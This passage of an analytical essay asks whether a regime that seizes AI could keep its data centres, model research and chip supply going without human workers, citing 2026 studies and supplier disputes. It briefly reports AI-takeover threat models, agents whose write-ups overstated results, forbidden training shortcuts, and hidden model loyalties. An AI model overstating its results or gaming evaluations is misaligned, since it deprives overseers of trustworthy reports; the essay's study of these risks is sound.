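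Other operators are at an earlier stage. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google has tested robots for handling hard drives and is interested in using them on GPU racks, which weigh much more than ordinary ones. Fortune (2026) describes robot dogs that patrol sites and look for puddles and leaks but don't fix the leaks. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) predicted that basic hands-on tasks would move towards partial autonomy two to four years after January 2026, and that buildings designed for robots would take longer.

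Freezing makes it harder to benefit from these designs, because a regime that installs no new hardware keeps its existing racks. If it froze in 2026, nearly all of those racks would be full of cables and built for human technicians. A regime that kept building could order racks that robots can service, but it would depend on many more people while building.

### Untrained people with expert instructions

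The alternative is for an AI to supply the knowledge while a person does the physical work. Suppose a server drops off the network. A recruit with a camera and an earpiece walks to the rack the AI names and points the camera at the ports. The AI reads the labels, identifies the right transceiver and tells the recruit to reseat it. It then checks the link and, if the link is still down, sends the recruit for a cleaning kit.

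Data-centre companies already sell a service called remote hands, in which on-site staff follow instructions from a customer's engineer elsewhere. An AI guide would take the engineer's place. In *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, Sheera (2026) quotes a Meta worker who told WIRED that the company wants people "just capable enough to follow AI instructions and not mess anything up". That is one employee's complaint, and there is little public evidence on how well AI-guided novices repair data centres.

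An AI watching through a camera still cannot feel whether a plug has latched or stop a hand that is about to touch the wrong thing. Hong and colleagues found that moving a cable to reach a part can disrupt the links it belongs to, even when a trained technician does it. A novice will probably move more cables. The chips cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, according to another Fortune (2026) article, so dropping an eight-chip server could destroy $200,000 to $320,000 worth of chips.

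In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how many guided workers it would take to sustain a large population of AI systems. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Lee is a journalist who covers AI. Cotra thinks thousands of unskilled people working alongside millions of robots might be enough. Lee first estimated tens of millions of people, then said it might be millions or hundreds of millions. Both expect guided workers to be able to sustain AI systems well before robots can do so alone.

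Lee argues that a robot may do 99 percent of a job, but a person has to be there for the rest, and the jobs are scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces. If a mine in Chile supplies something the AI needs, for example, there has to be a person at that mine.

Running a frozen fleet is a much smaller job than running the economy they have in mind. It needs no mines or chip factories while its stock of parts lasts, and most of the work is in a limited number of buildings. By the earlier estimate, 10 gigawatts of data centres need roughly 3,300 to 8,300 people on site with hardly any robots, which is already within Cotra's range. After a walkout, a regime would lack skill, which the AI could supply. Lee's point still holds for the power lines and gas pipelines that feed the sites, because they cover long distances and crews have to travel to each fault.

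### What guidance does to refusal

AI guidance greatly enlarges the pool of possible replacements. Suppose a campus needs 100 technicians and 300 qualified people live nearby. The campus will be short-staffed if more than two-thirds of them refuse. Now suppose that any of the area's 60,000 working-age adults could do the job with spoken instructions from an AI. The campus would then be short-staffed only if more than 99.8 percent of them refused.

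The experts' refusal then loses most of its force, because almost anyone willing to do the work can replace them. Nobody can organise a whole town as completely as a union can organise 300 technicians. This weakens the earlier suggestion that hands-on technicians may be the last people a regime cannot do without. Their leverage comes from their knowledge as well as their physical work, and an AI that can do desk work can pass much of that knowledge on to others.

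Lee imagined a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people in headsets carry them out. He doubts that people would put up with such a life, and hopes they wouldn't. A job at a data centre would feel more ordinary, since many warehouse workers already take instructions through a headset. But recruits would know whom they were working for, and their neighbours might be angry with them.

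Guidance helps novices least with electrical and cooling work. A novice who has been told which breaker to open could still make a mistake that kills them and cuts power to the whole data hall. A regime might accept deaths that a company would not, but it could not accept losing many halls. Experienced electricians and cooling engineers would therefore keep their leverage longer than server technicians.

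### Recruits, soldiers and coerced workers

A regime that controls a state could send soldiers. They are used to following instructions, and most armies have their own electricians, generator mechanics and network specialists. Even if the 10-gigawatt fleet needed 8,300 people, that would be only a small part of a large army. A regime based in a company has no soldiers and no power to conscript, so it would have to pay recruits or contractors, who can quit.

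Soldiers can refuse too, and Sharp counted on that. But a soldier who would not fire on a crowd may see little wrong with replacing a power supply, because the work looks harmless and the harm it makes possible happens elsewhere.

The remaining option is to force technicians to work. Cotra points out that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious concern. Cotra was discussing an AI takeover, but the same reasoning applies to a human regime, because guarding 100 people at one site is much easier than forcing a whole industry to work.

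The usual reply is that unwilling workers do damage, on purpose or because they don't care. Simple repairs are easy to check, especially when the camera that guides a worker also records the work. Some damage is harder to trace. If a link starts failing a week after a repair, the cause may be dirt, a worn part, clumsiness or malice.

Even a bad crew can be much better than none, though. Suppose a fleet loses 24 percent of its servers a year to faults. If a willing crew repairs nine-tenths of the failed servers, the fleet takes 29 years to halve. If a resentful crew repairs just as many but ruins three healthy servers for every ten it fixes, the fleet halves in a little under eight years. If nobody repairs anything, it halves in 2.9 years.

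That calculation covers only damage to single servers. One coerced worker at a cooling pump or a main breaker could stop thousands of servers at once, so a regime would have little use for such workers there unless people it trusted understood the equipment well enough to check their work.

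## Can AI train better models without human researchers?

Researchers do almost all the work of training better models at a computer, so a regime that lost them would need AI that could do their jobs, but not robots. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code for this work and has sped it up considerably at one leading company. In public tests, though, AI has not yet completed an open-ended research project with a good result on its own.

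### From an idea to a finished model

A better model usually begins with an idea, such as a different mix of training data. Engineers write code to test the idea on a small model, and researchers judge whether the gain is real and likely to hold for a larger one. Other staff collect and clean the data. The large training run then uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Afterward, testers measure what the finished model can do and how it behaves.

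Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides this work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, each with an automation score from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). One category covers monitoring training runs, maintaining chip clusters and keeping the finished service reliable. Some of the people who build models therefore do much the same work as the people who run existing AI under a freezing regime.

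The table gives a rough picture of each step in late 2026.

| Step | What AI does | What people still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Searches past research, suggests directions, combines known methods | Deciding which problems are worth the effort; most new methods |
| Writing code | Writes most of it, including many of the tests | Setting the goal, reviewing important changes |
| Running experiments | Starts, debugs and repeats hundreds of runs | Setting budgets and priorities |
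| Judging results | Reads measurements quickly but may mistake luck for progress | Deciding what a result means and when to give up on an idea |
| Preparing data | Writes, sorts and filters examples | Deciding what the model should learn |
| Large training run | Watches for faults and handles routine ones | Approving the plan, dealing with unfamiliar failures |
| Testing | Writes and runs tests, drafts reports | Deciding what to test for and whether to believe the answer |

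Coding has changed most. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reported in May that the vast majority of people its author met at frontier labs coded entirely through AI. This is roughly what researchers expected when Owen interviewed them for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). They thought AI would take over engineering more easily than coming up with ideas.

More code does not speed up research by the same factor. METR (2026), in a July note on Anthropic, used the formula

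speed-up = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. Eight times as much code and a coding share of one half give a speed-up of about 2.8. Other standard assumptions gave between 2.3 and 2.9. The calculation treats new code as equal in quality to the old and no wordier. If half of it were padding, M would be 4 and the speed-up would be 2.

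### Recipes, refreshes and inventions

"Training a new model" can mean three quite different jobs, and a regime may need only the easiest.

A regime that has seized an AI company holds the code, data and settings of the last training run. Reusing them would produce a model about as good as the one it has, which could still be useful if, for instance, it wanted a smaller version for a shrinking fleet. The job needs engineers who can keep a long run going, and AI already helps with it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page document describing the models' testing does not mention this contribution.

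Refreshing a model means training it further on new material, such as recent events or changes in the law. Data specialists must choose the material, and testers must check that the update has not damaged other abilities. This work needs few inventors, but a refresh that goes wrong could spoil a service the regime relies on.

Companies compete to hire researchers to invent better methods. A good method gets more ability out of the same chips, so it is especially valuable to a regime that cannot buy new ones.

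A great deal of AI development is tuning, which falls between following a known recipe and inventing a new method. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits a small model's training code and keeps the changes that help. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy as saying that the adjustments were real but not yet ground-breaking research. The successful ones included new values for existing settings and a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. A lucky seed is unlikely to help a larger model, but better settings might. A regime could probably keep improving its models this way for some time after the last researcher who could invent new methods had left.

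### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can match researchers at part of their thinking. It separates the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours of chip time.

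Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and gave them the same budget and the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed

for the two to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to equal what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

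Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models are quickly getting faster at reaching an expert's answer, and their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. They are improving much more slowly at going beyond that answer. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months relative to the expert's, with no sign of acceleration.

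Anthropic has examined a similar skill in real research sessions. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 50 percent of cases, and Claude Mythos did so in 60 percent.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent altered a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI can invent new methods.

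The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

The tasks also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts it was compared with had worked with scores, so 0.54 is a lower bound. Still, the drop is about what one would expect if much of a researcher's skill lies in working out what to measure.

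### What happens when AI gets the whole project

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and additional money for chips. The original human authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

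The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, and people stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agents' own software and a deadline extension. But their judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the same work.

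Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the questions themselves, so they might have preferred their own approach. Those biases could explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores this low. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly for Epoch AI. They tested whether models could find a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent one they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models that already knew of the technique did better but did not fully match it.

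This is a hard standard because a published method is one that worked when many other human ideas failed. An ordinary researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. The newer models' results also suggest that AI can use an invention it has read about more easily than it can make one. A regime could exploit that for as long as researchers elsewhere kept publishing.

Newer models still show weak judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

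### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest look inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on a combined index of tests before and after October 2025.

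Progress had become about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

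METR also reported that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

Sources disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the chips that run experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for those extra chips reduces AI's share to less than half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment and says a simple extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself.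 Tadepalli's objection matters more for a regime with a fixed number of chips, because it would get the faster researchers without the extra chips.

Anthropic's statements have moved closer to METR's view. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version of that report was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

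On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones, and Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. The announcement is therefore a forecast by a company with unusually good information, and does not mean today's models can replace its researchers.

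### Why the results differ

METR measured how fast people work with AI, while Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI measured what AI achieves alone. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent coding and running experiments and 20 spent deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days and the team is more than three times as productive. But if the people then stop working, the deciding and interpreting go undone, and the project may produce nothing useful. The measurements of what AI achieves alone therefore matter more for the engineer-refusal check.

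The tests also used different models. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, so it was somewhat worse than the best experts by that measure too. Opus 5.5 might write better papers. With a doubling time of three months, a result from July is weak evidence of what AI will do the following summer.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the work has clear scores. AI does best on tasks where it can try something, see a score and try again. Kirgis and colleagues list several such successes, including agents that beat experts at training small language models quickly. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the work on a leading model can be scored this way. If most of it can, a regime could lose nearly all of its researchers and still make progress. But its progress would stall without the people who make the unscored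 decisions if a few of those decisions each year account for most of the gains.

### Why the larger workforce may go first

How soon AI can do a group's work depends on what the work consists of, so a small workforce won't necessarily be replaced before a large one. The number of workers mainly affects how hard they are to organise, buy off or watch.

A company might have 2,000 researchers and engineers, and 700 people at the one campus where its models run. If AI took over 90 percent of the desk work and robots took over 10 percent of the physical work, the company would need 200 people at desks and 630 on site. The desk workforce would then be the smaller of the two, though its original size didn't make it easier to automate.

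Research has other features that favour early automation. Its code and test scores are digital records that the next model can learn from. A failed experiment on a small model wastes a few chip-hours, whereas a mistake at a main breaker shuts down a data hall. Companies also gain more from automating the work of researchers, their scarcest staff.

If AI does automate research before physical work, a regime that wants better models will need hardly more people than one that only runs its existing models. Both will need electricians, cooling engineers and technicians, though the improving regime will need somewhat more of them because training wears out power equipment and new software brings new faults. But recruits guided by AI can replace many technicians before robots can, so workers may not lose their leverage in the order that AI automates their jobs.

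The last few researchers may remain necessary for much longer than the average suggests. If AI can do everything except choose problems and recognise a real result, the number of people at keyboards might fall from 200 to 20 and stay there. Each would be very hard to replace, though a regime could buy off such a small group or accept slower progress from less talented loyalists.

Partial automation can also make a walkout by researchers fail, by shortening the time it takes to replace them. In the earlier example, the regime's models would fall dangerously behind its rival's in 18 months, and rebuilding the team would take 24 months. If AI does the coding and explains the old team's work to the new researchers, rebuilding might take 12 months. The researchers who left would then lose their leverage, even though AI still could not invent a training method.

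### What installed chips allow

A regime that improves its models without buying chips soon meets a different limit. Ideas need testing, and tests need chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing available for experiments. Ten times as much labour on the same chips makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point is safe: a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

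AI researchers also run on chips, which human researchers do not. Suppose a regime has N chips for research and uses a share s of them to run its AI researchers, each chip doing e units of research work. The pace of progress is then proportional to

(esN)^0.55 × ((1 − s)N)^0.45 = e^0.55 × s^0.55 × (1 − s)^0.45 × N

The best split puts 55 percent of the chips into AI researchers and 45 percent into experiments. Whatever the split, the pace is proportional to N. A lab with human researchers would slow by about 27 percent if it lost half of the chips it uses for experiments, but a lab staffed by AI would slow by half if it lost half of all its chips. Replacing researchers with AI thus makes a regime depend less on people and more on hardware. If the regime needed 60 percent of its chips for surveillance and administration, research could go at no more than 40 percent of the pace all the chips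 would allow.

Better models can offset this, because each one may do more research per chip. In the formula, doubling e speeds up progress by 46 percent. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year, e would have to rise by only about 19 percent a year to make up for the loss.

It is an open question whether such gains could compound, with each model producing a better successor ever faster on the same hardware. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments would be enough to cause this acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

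A large fleet can run many small experiments. The research project OpenRSI plans tests of AI researchers that need up to 20,864 H100-hours each, more than 500 times TasteVal's budget. Abilene, with the equivalent of about a million H100s, could in principle supply that much computing in 75 seconds. Computing becomes scarce when a promising method has to be tested at full size, which is necessary because some gains vanish in larger models. If a full run occupies most of the fleet for three months, the regime can do at most four a year, however fast its AI works. Much further progress would require new chips, and the regime would then need the people who make them.

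### Trusting a model that nobody can check

Without human researchers, AI would have to judge whether a new model was any good. Agents' reports are not yet reliable enough for that. Owen and Bye knew what the human method had achieved, so they could tell that their agents' write-ups overstated the results. In a test by Kirgis and colleagues, human experts rejected both papers, and AI reviewers criticised them too. But because both papers were bad, nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

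Deliberate cheating seems to be a smaller problem with current models, at least in these tests. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for forbidden shortcuts and confirmed its findings by hand. The most common was training on data meant only for checking progress. The auditor found no violations in the strongest models' final submissions, but the designers had worked hard to leave few opportunities to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues also saw no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

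Officials without any expertise can check some of a new model's abilities by giving it ordinary work and seeing how well it does. They would find it much harder to check how the model would behave in a crisis that no test had imitated. The regime would also lose the protection against secret loyalties that comes from having many engineers work on a model. Even for specialists, the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

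Mistakes can also accumulate from one model to the next. If each new model has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw that the AI testers miss, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations is about 40 percent, and a flawed model may help train and test its successors. A regime that freezes its AI takes this risk only once, with a model it can observe for years.

The AI might also refuse to cooperate. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left the missing results out. A regime that had lost its researchers could not ignore a refusal as easily, since it might have nobody who could tell whether a safeguard had been triggered by mistake or the AI was really objecting to the regime's orders.

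These risks give a cautious regime a reason to keep some human experts even after it no longer needs them to improve its AI. It could accept slower improvement if it lost its inventors, but without people to test new models, it would have to give power to a system based only on that system's own evaluation of itself. Testers may therefore keep their leverage longer than the researchers whose work they check.

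## What must chipmakers and other suppliers provide?

A regime that had replaced its own technicians and researchers would still depend on companies it does not own, many of them in other countries, for models, chips, software and spare parts. Employees who want to refuse must first find out what their colleagues will do, and those who stay can keep a service running. But a company's managers can withdraw the service with a single decision, and a foreign government can order them to withdraw it even if nobody at the company wants to.

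Companies also have reasons not to refuse. They lose revenue, a rival may take their place, and they may offend their own government. Several disputes in 2026 tested how effective a supplier's refusal is. The customers were an elected government and ordinary businesses, but an illegitimate regime would depend on its suppliers in the same ways.

### Customers who rent a model

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on computers that its developer controls, and the developer can cut off their access.

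On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and it did so late that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought this was a poor reason to recall the model.

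*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and access would start to return the next day. A foreign government's decision had therefore cut off customers abroad from the models for more than two weeks. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so customers content with slightly weaker AI lost much less than those who needed the best.

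A company acting on its own usually gives more warning. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days later, which was the longest notice its contract allowed. Until then, it would supply no new models, including the forthcoming Astra. This gave Cursor about 11 weeks to replace the existing models, but a customer that needed the newest model would fall behind as soon as Astra came out.

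Cursor already had other suppliers. Its chief executive said OpenAI served only 5 percent of Cursor's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, and an Anthropic co-founder promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also offered Grok 4.5, which it had released in July with SpaceX's AI division, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

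OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline in November and on 2 December announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX got access to the Astra models for more developers and businesses (Reuters (2026), *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*). OpenAI may therefore have used the threat to win better terms, though both companies also had commercial reasons to settle.

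### Customers who hold the model

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about what a supplier can do after handing over a model. The Pentagon had been using special versions of Claude since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive refused two uses of the company's models in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label the company a supply chain risk, and force a change under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. The government ended the relationship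 the next day, when President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

Anthropic could not have switched off the models the Pentagon was already using. Once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model, and only the contract limits how the Pentagon uses it. To improve a delivered model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement.

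The Pentagon had argued otherwise in a March memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable its model during a military operation. Anthropic replied in an April court filing that it had no such "kill switch" (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)), and the government later backed away from the claim.

A regime could freeze its AI, but a military competing with others would want newer models. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a ban on Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the point about the kill switch, which was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges therefore saw the Pentagon as still dependent on its supplier, but only because it wants newer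 models.

In August, the California court set aside a similar designation under a different law. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The dispute also gives a rough idea of how long a large customer needs to change suppliers. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The Pentagon allowed 180 days, although OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Pentagon set that limit for itself, so the actual work may take less time. But if a ministry did need 180 days to move its work to another model, and it rented a hosted model and got 76 days' notice, as Cursor did, it would go 104 days without a model. If it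 held a copy that the supplier couldn't switch off, it could keep using the old model until the new one was ready.

Even a customer with its own copy of an AI model may depend on other companies to run it. The Pentagon, for example, uses Claude through contractors and cloud companies, which could refuse to run it even though Anthropic cannot switch it off.

### When someone else owns the chips

AI companies often rent the computers that run their models. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at its Colossus sites, according to a SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026). The agreement runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Reflection, a start-up that develops openly available models, pays SpaceX $150 million a month. Either company can end that deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to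 Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

A regime that took over an AI company might therefore obtain the weights but lose many of the chips three months later, and the weights would be of little use without chips to run them. In an emergency, the chips' owner might not wait 90 days, leaving the courts to decide later who was right.

### What suppliers can withhold, and how fast it matters

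The table compares a freezing regime with one attempting full advance. The times are rough estimates for a case where nobody else supplies the missing item.

| What the supplier withholds | Freezing regime | Regime attempting full advance | Time until it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Stops | Stops | Hours to about 11 weeks |
| Rented chips | Stops, or shrinks if it owns some chips | The same | About 90 days under published contracts |
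| New versions of a model | No effect | Falls behind unless it can train its own | From the next release |
| Software updates | Keeps running, with more and more security holes | The same, and new chips may lack working software | Months |
| Licences for chip-design software | No effect | Stops or delays new designs | Days to months, depending on the licence |
| Spare parts | Shrinks slowly | Shrinks somewhat faster, because training strains equipment | Months to years |
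| New chips | No effect until too few old ones are left | Growth stops | Weeks to months for the advancing regime, years for the freezing one |
| Lithography machines | No effect | Cannot build or enlarge advanced chip factories | Years |
| Servicing of those machines | No effect | Chip output falls | Weeks to months |

A regime that improves AI models on chips it has already installed can do without new chips and lithography machines for as long as better methods make up for its ageing hardware. But a regime that has always rented its models has no weights to improve.

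Losing software updates does little harm at first, but losing a licence can do harm sooner because some programs stop working when a subscription ends. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China for about five weeks in 2025. Existing AI services there could keep running because finished chips don't need design software to operate.

A regime may need a spare power transformer before it needs spare chips, and a large new transformer often takes more than two years to arrive even when the manufacturer is willing to sell. A regime that only runs existing AI may therefore depend more on makers of electrical equipment than on Nvidia.

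New chips matter most to a regime with rivals. Suppose two states start with a million chips each. One keeps buying, and its fleet grows by half every year. The other can't buy any and loses 3 percent of its chips a year. After two years, the first has 2.25 million chips and the second has about 940,000, or 42 percent as many. The gap in computing power is even wider, because the first state's new chips are faster. But if the second state only wants to keep its present surveillance and administration running, what matters is the 6 percent of its own capacity that it has lost.

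Losing access to lithography machines would affect most regimes only indirectly, because they buy finished chips from factories abroad. A state with its own chip factories depends on the machines' manufacturer long after delivery, because some faults can be repaired only by the manufacturer. Suppose a factory has 20 machines, and each has a 10 percent chance a month of developing such a fault. Six months after the manufacturer withdraws its service staff, only about half of the machines would still be running.

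### How a factory makes an advanced chip

To make an AI chip, designers at a company such as Nvidia or Google first write a description of what the circuits should do. Software turns this description into a layout of tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most of this software. Specialists then use the layout to make a set of masks, patterned plates that work like stencils.

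The factory starts with wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon. A machine coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of one mask onto it. Other machines wash away part of the film, etch the exposed material, add a thin layer of metal or insulator and polish the surface flat. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, and each pattern has to line up with the one below to within a few millionths of a millimetre. Altogether a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, which take about three months.

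The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines that use it. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Air and glass would absorb the light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship these machines to China, which has limited what Chinese factories can make.

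When the wafer is finished, machines cut it into chips and test them. A packaging plant then mounts each good chip next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Anyone who refuses to do their part at any of these stages can hold up the finished product. For example, a state that had everything except the memory could not make a modern AI chip.

### Why the knowledge is hard to copy

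TSMC and ASML employ more than 120,000 people, whose work involves more than following set instructions. Process engineers adjust temperatures, gas flows and timings when measurements start to drift. Equipment engineers repair the machines and learn the quirks of each one, and ASML's own staff work inside its customers' factories. Much of their knowledge is tacit, and some of it applies only to one machine.

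Small differences in skill have large effects because the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose making a chip takes 1,000 steps, and an error in any of them ruins it. If each step goes right 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the chips work. At 99.9 percent, only 37 percent do, and at 99 percent, practically none do. A newcomer with the right machines and documents who was very good at every step could still produce almost no working chips.

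TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that tacit knowledge is hard to transfer even for the company that has it. In July 2023, TSMC delayed its first factory there from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install its equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers, and the factory did open. Tacit knowledge can therefore be transferred abroad when the people who have it are willing to teach, but a regime that chipmakers refused to help would not have those teachers.

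### How much of chipmaking machines already do

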